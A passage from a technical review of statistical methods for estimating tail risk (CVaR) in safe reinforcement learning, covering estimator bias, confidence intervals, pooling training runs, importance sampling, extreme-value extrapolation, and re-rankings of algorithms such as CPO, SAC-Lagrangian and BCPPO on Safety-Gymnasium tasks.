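| Estimated CVaR_0.1 | 20 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 100 | Impossible | 37% |
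| 200 | Impossible | 18% |
| 300 or more | 18% | 8% |

In 37% of 100-episode tests the event never occurs, and the policy looks perfectly safe. With 20 episodes, the worst tenth is two episodes, so the estimate can only be 0, 500 or 1,000. The few estimates of 500 or 1,000 offset the many zeros, so the average over many 20-episode tests is still 99.5, but a researcher who runs only one test does not see that average.

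In other cases, the average estimate is too low as well. The minimisation form of CVaR shows why. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024), a paper on planning with incomplete information, writes the sample version as

sample CVaR_α = min over k of { k + Σ max(0, C_i − k) / (αn) },

where the sum runs over the n episodes. Let k* be the value of k that gives the true CVaR. If researchers always inserted k*, the expression would equal the true CVaR on average. The estimator instead chooses k afresh for each sample to make the expression as small as possible. It can therefore never exceed the value at k*, and its average can't exceed the true CVaR.

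The bias is larger when the event's probability is close to the tail fraction. For a policy whose episode cost is 200 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the true CVaR_0.1 is 200.

| Episodes | Episodes in the worst tenth | Average estimate of CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 130 |
| 20 | 2 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 192 |

If a sample happens to contain more costly episodes than expected, the extra ones fall outside the worst tenth and do not raise the estimate. If it contains fewer, zero-cost episodes enter the worst tenth and lower the estimate. Evaluations with fewer episodes therefore make a policy look safer, so researchers should compare sample CVaRs only when they come from the same number of episodes.

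### Intervals for CVaR

A bootstrap is the easiest way to get an interval. The researcher draws n episodes at random with replacement from the n observed ones, calculates CVaR, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But if the original sample contains no costly episode, the redrawn samples won't either, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. For the policy with an event in 1% of episodes, this happens in 37% of 100-episode tests, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 63% of the time.

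Other intervals rely only on a known maximum cost, here 1,000. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* quotes a bound that Brown proved in 2007. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by no more than

(highest cost − lowest cost) × √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) ).

With 100 episodes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1,431, which is larger than the highest possible cost. Reducing it to 100 would take about 20,500 episodes. The margin depends on n only through αn, the number of episodes in the tail. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves the formula by, in effect, replacing the range of costs with CVaR itself, so a policy with a low CVaR needs fewer episodes. But a researcher can't calculate that margin directly, because it depends on the true CVaR, which is unknown.

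*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) builds a bound from a band around the whole cost distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes above any cost level exceeds the observed share by at most

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

for all levels at once. To get an upper bound on CVaR, the researcher moves a share ε of the episodes from the cheap end of the sample to the maximum cost and recalculates. With 100 episodes, ε is 12%, so the whole worst tenth moves to 1,000 and the bound is 1,000, however low the observed costs are. With 1,500 episodes that all cost zero, the bound is still 316.

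The bound is much tighter when no episode had any cost, because the researcher needs to limit the violation rate at only one threshold. If none of 1,500 episodes had any cost, then with 95% confidence at most 0.2% of the policy's episodes have a cost. Even if each of those had a cost of 1,000, CVaR_0.1 would be at most 0.002 × 1,000/0.1 = 20. By the same calculation, about 1,200 cost-free episodes are enough to show that CVaR_0.1 is at most 25, but 100 show only that it is below about 300. A tail-safe verdict from 100 episodes is therefore an estimate and could be badly wrong.

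### Combining training runs

All of these intervals describe one fixed policy, not the algorithm that trained it. Suppose runs differ in their true mean cost with standard deviation B, and episodes within a run differ with standard deviation W. With R runs of n episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

B²/R + W²/(Rn).

Adding episodes to each run shrinks only the second term. For example, if B is 30 and W is 50, three runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 17.6. Using 1,000 episodes per run reduces it only to 17.3, while spreading the original 300 episodes over ten runs reduces it to 9.9.

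The researcher also has to decide whether to calculate CVaR for each run and average the results, as Tetteh and Fleming do, or to pool all the episodes first. Suppose three training runs produce policies with constant costs of 0, 0 and 60. Each policy's CVaR equals its constant cost, so the average CVaR_0.1 is 20, the same as the mean cost. If the episodes are pooled, a third of them cost 60, so the worst tenth all cost 60 and the pooled CVaR_0.1 is 60.

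When runs have equal length, the CVaR of the pooled episodes is at least the average of the runs' CVaRs. For any k, the expression in the minimisation form, applied to the pool, is the average of the same expression for the separate runs, and each run's expression is at least that run's CVaR. The pooled CVaR equals the average when a single k is optimal for every run. Pooling can give a higher value because it takes the worst tenth of all episodes, whichever runs they come from, instead of the worst tenth of every run, including runs whose worst tenth is harmless.

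Requiring every run to pass separately is an alternative to pooling, but it isn't always stricter. The table compares the three criteria for sets of three runs with 100 episodes each.

| Costs in the three runs | Average CVaR_0.1 | Pooled CVaR_0.1 | Highest CVaR_0.1 of any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 0; always 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Always 0; always 0; 60 in ten episodes, otherwise 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
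| Always 25; always 25; 250 in one episode, otherwise 0 | 25 | 32.5 | 25 |

With a budget of 25, the last set passes when each run is evaluated separately but fails when the episodes from all runs are pooled. The worst 30 pooled episodes are one that cost 250 and 29 that cost 25, so their mean cost is 32.5.

The right criterion depends on the use. The average estimates the tail cost to expect from a newly trained policy. The pool describes the costs faced by someone who trains a policy once and runs an episode without checking the policy first. A company that tests each policy before using it cares mostly about the share of training runs that pass.

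That share needs an interval as well, and the arithmetic is the same as for clean episodes.

| Training runs, all of which passed | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The three tail-safe HalfCheetah policies that Tetteh and Fleming trained with a penalty on mean cost could thus have come from a method that fails more often than it works. A test that requires every run to pass also gets harder as the number of runs grows. If each training run has a 20% chance of failing, three runs all pass 51% of the time, but ten runs all pass only 11% of the time, so the test would penalise researchers for training more policies. Publishing both the number of runs that passed and the total number of runs avoids this.

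*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates risk between training runs from risk between episodes. It calculates one CVaR from the final performance of all the training runs and another from repeated episodes of one fixed policy. If three runs produce policies that cost 0, 0 and 60 in every episode, all the risk is between runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses these measures, including the CVaR over episodes of a fixed policy.

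### The interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend summarising returns with the interquartile mean instead of the median or mean. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much published averages depend on luck. The median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs to stabilise, and the mean can depend on a few games with enormous scores. The interquartile mean gives narrower confidence intervals than the median and changes little when one run does unusually well.

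The interquartile mean of cost leaves out the quarter of runs with the highest costs, which are the runs a safety evaluation is meant to find. Leaving out extreme values may make more sense for return, where the aim is to measure typical performance. If six of eight runs have a mean cost of 10 and the other two have 400, the mean is 107.5 and the interquartile mean is 10. The problem can be worse when researchers combine tasks, as Agarwal and colleagues do. With five runs on each of eight tasks, the discarded quarter is ten runs, enough to hide an algorithm that fails in every run on two of the tasks.

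Two of their other tools are better suited to cost. They plot the share of runs that score above each level, and the same plot for cost would show the high-cost runs. They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. The counterpart for cost is the average excess over the budget.

### Resampling runs, then episodes

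A bootstrap can take account of both sources of variation if it follows the structure of the experiment:

1. Draw R training runs at random from the R available, allowing repeats.
2. For each run drawn, draw n episodes at random from its n episodes, again allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the statistic, for example the average or pooled CVaR_0.1.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

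Chan and colleagues resample whole runs this way to get their intervals. Resampling individual episodes from the pool instead would treat three policies as if they were hundreds. With 100 episodes from each of the runs with costs of 0, 0 and 60, it gives an interval for the mean of about 17 to 23. Resampling runs first gives 0 to 60, because about 30% of the draws leave out the bad run and 4% contain only the bad run.

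The wide interval is uninformative, but it accurately reflects how little three runs can show. If all three runs had cost 0, the bootstrap would give an interval from 0 to 0, for the same reason as with clean episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried several kinds of interval on a small navigation problem. With ten runs, four of the intervals missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in that example. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs could suffice, but they combined 26 games, so each interval was based on 260 scores.

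Chan and colleagues compare algorithms with a permutation test, which checks how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per algorithm on a single task, the six runs can be divided into two groups in only 20 ways. Even if every run of one algorithm is safer than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold. With five runs per algorithm, the p-value can be as low as 0.008.

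### What five runs of 300 episodes can support

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, used a larger sample than most evaluations to test JointSAC, a training method that combines reward and safety in one value estimate. They trained five policies on each of eleven tasks and ran each policy for 300 episodes, or 1,500 episodes per task. Eight of the tasks are velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. An adversary pushes the robot's torso throughout, so the test is harder than the standard one. The aim is zero cost, and the highest mean cost they report for JointSAC on any task is 0.03.

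The reported cost is 0.00 ± 0.00 on seven tasks. If this means that no step was unsafe, the average violation rate of the five policies is below 0.2% and their pooled CVaR_0.1 is at most 20. For any one policy, the 300 episodes show only that its violation rate is at most 1% and its CVaR_0.1 is at most about 100. Five successful training runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% among new runs.

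However, a mean cost printed as 0.00 does not guarantee that there were no unsafe steps, because any mean below 0.005 rounds to 0.00. Over 1,500 episodes, that allows up to seven unsafe steps. If there were seven, each in a different episode, the Wilson interval for the violation rate would run from 0.2% to 1.0%.

Rounding matters less on Hopper-v4, the task with the highest mean cost, 0.03 ± 0.08. The ± figure must be the standard deviation across the five runs, because whole-number episode costs averaging 0.03 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.15. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers with mean m can't exceed √5 × m, and reaches that limit only when four of them are zero. The mean here is at most 0.035 before rounding, so the limit is 0.078, which only just rounds to 0.08. At least 96% of the cost must therefore come from one run, whose mean cost is about 0.17.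 An episode should cost at most 1, because the violation in this task is a loss of balance that ends the episode. One policy therefore fell in about 50 of its 300 episodes while the other four hardly ever fell, which a reader couldn't tell from the mean alone.

A starker example in the same table is the PPO-Lagrangian baseline on a pole-balancing task. Its cost of 0.60 ± 0.55 is consistent with three policies that fail in every episode and two that never fail.

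The intervals above also assume that the runs are a random sample, but these runs are not. Rao and colleagues used five seeds on which other researchers had reported stable results for Safety-Gymnasium's algorithms, which may have helped the baselines more than JointSAC. The tuning of JointSAC's safety signal is a more direct concern. For each task, they set the signal's scale factor to the highest value that caused neither violations nor instability, so they chose the settings partly for low cost. New seeds, with the settings fixed beforehand, would give a fairer estimate.

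### Searching for failures

For much rarer events, ordinary testing becomes impractical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes and fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of random testing would have had a 93% chance of producing at least one fall. In an evaluation of a few thousand episodes, the policy would almost certainly have appeared never to fall.

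They instead look for the starting conditions most likely to cause a failure. The final policy fails too rarely to provide examples, so they train a neural network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. The network estimates f(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x. The search draws many starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest f, and repeats until the policy fails. For the median policy, this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it took 5 instead of 1,000.

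The method relies on the weaker policies' failures being related to the final policy's failures. In Safety Gym, an early policy might drive through hazards, while the final policy might get stuck only in an unusual cluster of them. A network trained on the early failures could then miss the cluster. A simpler search, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures in training, has a similar weakness. For one humanoid policy, it found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those cases.

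A search also does not measure how often failures would happen in normal use. Finding a collision in 33 attempts shows only that collisions are possible. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety.

### Importance sampling

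Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by oversampling difficult episodes and then correcting for the oversampling. Let p(x) be the normal probability of starting condition x and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure gets a weight W = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by n, the number of test episodes. For example, a failure from a starting condition that is 500 times as common in the test as normal gets a weight of 1/500. With this correction, the estimate equals the true failure rate on average.

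Suppose one layout in 1,000 has a cluster of hazards around the goal, and the policy fails in half of those layouts and in no others. The failure rate is 0.05%, so ordinary testing produces one failure per 2,000 episodes on average. If the tester makes half of the layouts clustered, each clustered episode gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. A test of 100 episodes would contain about 25 failures, and the estimate would be 25 × 0.002/100 = 0.05%.

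The correction works only if the test can produce every condition in which the policy might fail, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes. If the tester used only clustered layouts, the estimate would miss failures in other layouts. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* guards against this by mixing in some conditions from a broader distribution so that no condition has zero probability.

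If a test rarely samples a condition that causes failures, most runs of the test will miss it and underestimate the failure rate, and the occasional run that includes it will produce a very high estimate because the condition has a large weight. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reduce it by choosing conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), which gives the lowest variance if f is correct, and by using a network that predicts more failures for unfamiliar conditions.

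They measured how many episodes each method needs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. On the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 and random testing 510,000. On the driving task, the figures were 750 and 11,000. The gains are much smaller than for finding one failure, since a good estimate has to cover all the important ways of failing. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so they had no basis for choosing among those 36. Importance sampling led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

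The same weights work for CVaR if the researcher multiplies each episode's max(0, C − k) by its weight in the minimisation form. Episode cost may also make the search easier than a pass-or-fail signal does, because a cost of 150 can indicate that a layout is close to one that would cost 400. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses such graded outcomes to fit an approximation of the simulator that takes little compute to run, and uses it to choose where to sample. This helps only if costs rise gradually towards the dangerous region. On HalfCheetah, where the SAC-Lagrangian costs formed two separate clusters, costs in the low cluster might be of little use for finding the high one.

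### Extrapolating with extreme-value theory

Extreme-value methods use ordinary episodes and extrapolate beyond the worst of them. In the peaks-over-threshold approach, the researcher picks a high cost u and looks at how far the costs above it exceed it. For many distributions, if u is high enough, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

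Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, extreme values die out slowly, when it is zero they die out exponentially, and when it is negative they stop at a maximum. If a share ζ of episodes exceeds u and α is smaller than ζ, then

q = u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1) and CVaR_α = (q + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts this approach to policy training and chooses the threshold automatically, because picking it by hand at every update is impractical. The method requires ξ < 1, because otherwise the average of the tail is infinite.

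The extrapolation is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than u = 100, and σ is 50.

| ξ | CVaR_0.01 | CVaR_0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 | 380 |
| 0.2 | 345 | 635 |
| 0.4 | 498 | 1,289 |

With 100 excesses and a true ξ of 0.2, the standard error of the fitted ξ is about 0.12, so all three rows are plausible. The last figure is impossible if episode cost is capped at 1,000. A positive ξ implies a tail with no upper limit, so when costs are capped, a curve that fits moderate costs well may be wrong near the cap.

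*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) reports that training with these estimates can beat training with the ordinary sample CVaR when tail observations are scarce. Its experiments include hedging financial options, where losses have no such ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects for the error in the Pareto approximation and provides confidence intervals, but its evidence also favours the method mainly for heavy tails, so the method may be a poor match for costs in Safety Gym.

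The fit also assumes that the worst episodes continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. If moderate costs come from clipping the edges of hazards and extreme costs come from getting stuck inside one, the moderate costs provide little information about the extreme ones. For the policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 1,000, a sample without a 1,000-cost episode contains no excesses to fit.

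## How algorithm rankings change under tail statistics

Comparing a ranking by mean cost with a ranking by CVaR requires both figures for the same policies, and few studies publish both. Tetteh and Fleming (preprint, October 2026) report both for standard algorithms. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, preprint, August 2026) reports both for a new training method and six competitors. McCarthy and colleagues trained more policies per algorithm than either study, but measured a less extreme tail.

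Other work on tail-sensitive training can't be re-ranked this way. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets extreme costs, but its main comparison plots average cost over six training runs. *SteinGate* uses "tail feasibility", the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training. This is one minus a violation rate, and "tail" refers to the end of training rather than to extreme costs.

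### When two algorithms can change places

Suppose algorithm A has a lower mean cost than algorithm B. CVaR_α lies between the mean and the mean divided by α, so if B's mean is more than 1/α times A's, B must also have the higher CVaR_α. CVaR_0.1 can therefore reverse the ranking of two algorithms only if their means are within a factor of ten of each other, and CVaR_0.5 only if they are within a factor of two.

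Within that range, the order depends on how each algorithm's cost divides between its worst episodes and the rest. For α = 0.1,

mean cost = 0.1 × CVaR_0.1 + 0.9 × b,

where b is the average cost of the other nine-tenths of episodes. A has the lower mean and the higher CVaR_0.1 when its b is lower than B's by more than a ninth of the gap between their CVaRs. Since the formula is linear, it also holds for averages over training runs.

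### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms for a million steps with a budget of 25 and ran each final policy for their usual 100 episodes. Each average is based on one to four training runs.

Each evaluation episode has a fixed random seed, so all policies on a task face the same 100 starting layouts. This makes the comparison fairer, because no algorithm gets an easier set. But an unusual layout in the set affects every run, so training more policies would not average it out.

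| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | Rank by mean | Rank by CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 1 | 4 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 3 | 2 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 5 | 5 |
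| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 1 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 2 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 1 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 2 | 1 |

On PointGoal1, only CPO has a mean cost within the budget, but it falls from first place to fourth under CVaR_0.1. The other four algorithms keep their relative order. On each of the other two tasks, the two algorithms swap places. All nine entries have a CVaR_0.1 between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so none is tail-safe.

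Splitting the PointGoal1 means into the worst tenth of episodes and the rest explains CPO's fall.

| Algorithm | Share of cost in worst tenth | Average cost in worst tenth | Average cost in other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 73% | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 110 | 40 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 24% | 116 | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 26% | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42% | 229 | 36 |

CPO's mean cost is low only because of its ordinary episodes, whose average cost is about a seventh of TRPO-Lagrangian's. In the worst tenth of episodes, CPO's average cost is higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's. CPO would still rank first under a milder tail statistic such as CVaR_0.5, because its CVaR_0.5 can be at most 19/0.5 = 38, while every other algorithm's is at least its mean, which is 47 or higher.

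Tetteh and Fleming do not report the spread between training runs for these results, so the split may not describe a typical CPO policy. The same averages could come from three policies, one with a mean cost of 57 and a CVaR_0.1 of 417 and two with no cost. In that case, CPO's problem would be an occasional failed training run.

CPO's first place by mean cost may not be stable either. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPO's average cost on PointGoal1 exceeds the limit of 25. Those policies were trained for ten million steps instead of one million, which may explain the difference. After longer training, CPO might not rank first by mean cost, in which case switching to a tail statistic could not displace it from first place.

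The swap on PointGoal2 involves a single SAC-Lagrangian policy, but Tetteh and Fleming report similar figures from three runs in their second comparison (a mean of 55 and a CVaR_0.1 of 475), so that policy was not unusual for the algorithm. On PointButton1, the two means differ by only 7 and the CVaRs by 107, but TRPO-Lagrangian has only two runs there.

### Three methods on eight tasks

In the second comparison, Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. The table repeats the figures given earlier and adds the PPO-Lagrangian costs, each from three training runs. It also adds ± figures, which are population standard deviations across training runs. The last two columns rank OQ-SAC (O), SAC-Lagrangian (S) and PPO-Lagrangian (P) from lowest cost to highest.

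| Task | OQ-SAC mean; CVaR_0.1 | SAC-Lagrangian mean; CVaR_0.1 | PPO-Lagrangian mean; CVaR_0.1 | Order by mean | Order by CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0; 0 | 308; 597 ± 425 | 548; 581 ± 185 | O, S, P | O, P, S |
| Hopper | 0.1; 1.0 ± 1.3 | 70; 97 ± 137 | 7.5; 18 ± 18 | O, P, S | O, P, S |
| Ant | 0.9; 0.9 ± 0.6 | 2.9; 6.1 ± 2.0 | 4.1; 15 ± 8 | O, S, P | O, S, P |
| Walker2d | 2.4; 10.7 ± 10.1 | 1.6; 6.8 ± 9.6 | 52; 54 ± 41 | S, O, P | S, O, P |
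| PointGoal2 | 58; 358 ± 51 | 55; 475 ± 111 | 90; 297 ± 47 | S, O, P | P, O, S |
| PointButton1 | 99; 397 ± 111 | 45; 245 ± 65 | 71; 242 ± 51 | S, P, O | P, S, O |
| CarButton1 | 88; 468 ± 24 | 49; 331 ± 70 | 143; 419 ± 31 | S, O, P | S, P, O |
| PointPush1 | 20; 204 ± 139 | 8; 76 ± 18 | 49; 396 ± 89 | S, O, P | S, O, P |

The order of the algorithms on HalfCheetah, PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1 changes when they are ranked by CVaR_0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, instead of by mean cost over all episodes. On PointGoal2, the order of all four algorithms reverses. SAC-Lagrangian's policies there average 475 in the worst tenth of episodes and about 8 in the rest, for an overall mean of about 55. PPO-Lagrangian's average 297 and 67, for an overall mean of about 90. TRPO-Lagrangian falls between them on both measures, with an overall mean of 87 and a CVaR_0.1 of 350.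 Its figures come from the first comparison, which used the same protocol.

Some of these changes in order could be due to chance. With three runs, the standard error of an average is the population standard deviation divided by √2, so for two methods with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). The table applies this formula to every pair that changes order. With three runs per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

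| Task | Pair that changes order | Gap in CVaR_0.1 | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian | 16 | 328 | 0.05 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 58 | 0.05 |
| PointGoal2 | OQ-SAC and PPO-Lagrangian | 61 | 49 | 1.2 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian and OQ-SAC | 117 | 86 | 1.4 |
| CarButton1 | OQ-SAC and PPO-Lagrangian | 49 | 28 | 1.8 |
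| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian | 178 | 85 | 2.1 |

None of the six gaps reaches the threshold. On HalfCheetah and PointButton1, the new order is no more reliable than chance. The gap between SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 is the most convincing, but a high value is less surprising when it is the largest of six.

A ranking reversal also requires a real difference in mean cost, and Tetteh and Fleming publish no spreads for mean cost. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian and OQ-SAC have mean costs of 55 and 58, close enough that repeating the experiment could easily swap their order.

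The spreads in this table give a rough idea of the noise in the first comparison. The median standard deviation of CVaR_0.1 on the navigation tasks is 58, which would make the standard error of a difference between two three-run averages also about 58. CPO's CVaR_0.1 on PointGoal1 is only 29 above TRPO-Lagrangian's and 5 above FOCOPS's. PointGoal1 may be less noisy than these harder tasks, but CPO's exact rank under CVaR_0.1 remains uncertain.

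The evidence that tail statistics change pass-or-fail verdicts is stronger than the evidence that they change rankings. Of the 24 entries in the eight-task comparison, ten have a mean cost of 25 or less, and eight have an average CVaR_0.1 of 25 or less. Only five meet Tetteh and Fleming's criterion for a safe method, which is being tail-safe in every run.

For SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, the published averages are enough to show whether each policy met the budget. Measured CVaR_0.1 averages 76 across the three policies with a standard deviation of 18, so no policy's value can be below about 49, which is almost twice the budget. A policy's mean cost is at least a tenth of its CVaR_0.1, so any two of the means must add up to nearly 10 or more. Since the three means average 8, none can be above about 16. All three policies therefore met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR_0.1,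 even though SAC-Lagrangian ranks first on this task by both statistics.

### Seven methods with an artificial rare event

Hou and colleagues tested BCPPO, a variant of PPO that trains five networks to predict cost and discourages an action more strongly when their predictions disagree. They ran each of seven methods five times on each of five tasks, for a total of 175 training runs. The other six methods are four constrained algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and WCSAC) and two tail-aware versions of PPO. Of these two, CPPO gives extra weight to the highest-cost training episodes, and QR PPO predicts quantiles of future cost.

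The tasks are Goal1, Button1 and Push1 from Safety-Gymnasium, plus Hopper and Ant, all with nonstandard costs. At each step, the agent incurs a small cost that grows with the size of its action. Whenever the magnitude of its observation vector (its combined sensor readings) exceeds 15, the environment adds a cost of 10 on Goal1 and Push1, or 5 on the other tasks. Touching a hazard adds no cost by itself. Hou and colleagues call this a controlled stress test and acknowledge that the threshold does not mark the same physical boundary in each task.

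The limits on average cost per step in an episode are 0.65 on the three navigation tasks, 0.0159 on Hopper and 3.4 on Ant. The Ant limit is very loose. If we ignore the cost of actions, an agent could incur the extra cost of 5 at 68% of steps and still comply.

Each policy ran for 20 evaluation episodes, so its CVaR_0.05 is the cost rate of its worst episode. Eighteen of the 175 policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR, meaning each had at least one episode above the limit. This test is strict and its outcome is noisy, since a policy that exceeds the limit in 5% of its episodes would fail 64% of the time.

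In the averages over five runs, only two algorithms clearly meet the cost limit on mean cost but exceed it on CVaR, both on Push1. PPO-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 0.435 and a CVaR_0.05 of 1.332, and WCSAC has a mean cost of 0.608 and a CVaR_0.05 of 1.078. WCSAC on Hopper may be a third case, but its CVaR_0.05 of 0.016 is too close to the limit to tell after rounding.

The ranking of the seven methods does not change at all on Goal1 or Ant. On the other three tasks, five pairs change order:

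| Task | Method that moves up | Mean cost rate; CVaR_0.05 | Method it passes | Mean cost rate; CVaR_0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | WCSAC | 1.256; 1.384 | CPO | 1.049; 1.455 |
| Push1 | QR PPO | 0.143; 0.282 | CPPO | 0.128; 0.284 |
| Push1 | WCSAC | 0.608; 1.078 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.435; 1.332 |
| Hopper | BCPPO | 0.012; 0.013 | WCSAC | 0.010; 0.016 |
| Hopper | CPO | 0.013; 0.015 | WCSAC | 0.010; 0.016 |

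WCSAC's rank changes the most, falling from a tie for second to fifth on Hopper. All five gaps in CVaR_0.05 are smaller than one standard error, so none of these rank changes is established. The swap between CPPO and QR PPO is also in doubt because some of their Push1 runs used different optimiser settings from others.

The change on Hopper is small, but it affects the study's main result. Hou and colleagues claim that no other method has both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. On Hopper, WCSAC has a higher return than BCPPO (3,129 against 773) and a lower mean cost, so it would have beaten BCPPO on both measures if they had used mean cost instead of CVaR. The claim holds on Hopper only because BCPPO's CVaR, the average cost of its worst episodes, is 0.013 and WCSAC's is 0.016, a gap of about 0.7 standard errors.

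BCPPO has a higher return and a lower cost than the other method in the same 13 of 30 comparisons, whether cost is measured by its mean or by CVaR. Hou and colleagues found that the 95% intervals favour BCPPO on both return and CVaR in only three of these 13, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### CVaR_0.5 and CVaR_0.25 on shorter tasks

McCarthy and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC with ORAC, their extension of WCSAC. OQ-SAC was adapted from ORAC. While collecting training data, ORAC favours actions whose reward might be higher, and whose cost might be lower, than its networks predict on average. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 100 evaluation episodes per run. Each episode lasts 400 steps and has a cost budget of 10. The number after WCSAC or ORAC is the tail fraction used in training.

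| Task | Method | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 15.5 ± 5.1 | 25.4 ± 6.4 | 31.0 ± 6.9 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.1 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 11.9 ± 3.2 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 12.4 ± 2.0 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 3.9 ± 1.5 | 7.2 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 3.9 ± 1.1 | 7.2 ± 1.9 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
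| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 19.7 ± 4.3 | 29.4 ± 6.3 | 36.1 ± 8.6 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 6.7 ± 2.4 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 16.5 ± 6.0 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 5.4 ± 2.1 | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 13.2 ± 5.2 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 4.7 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

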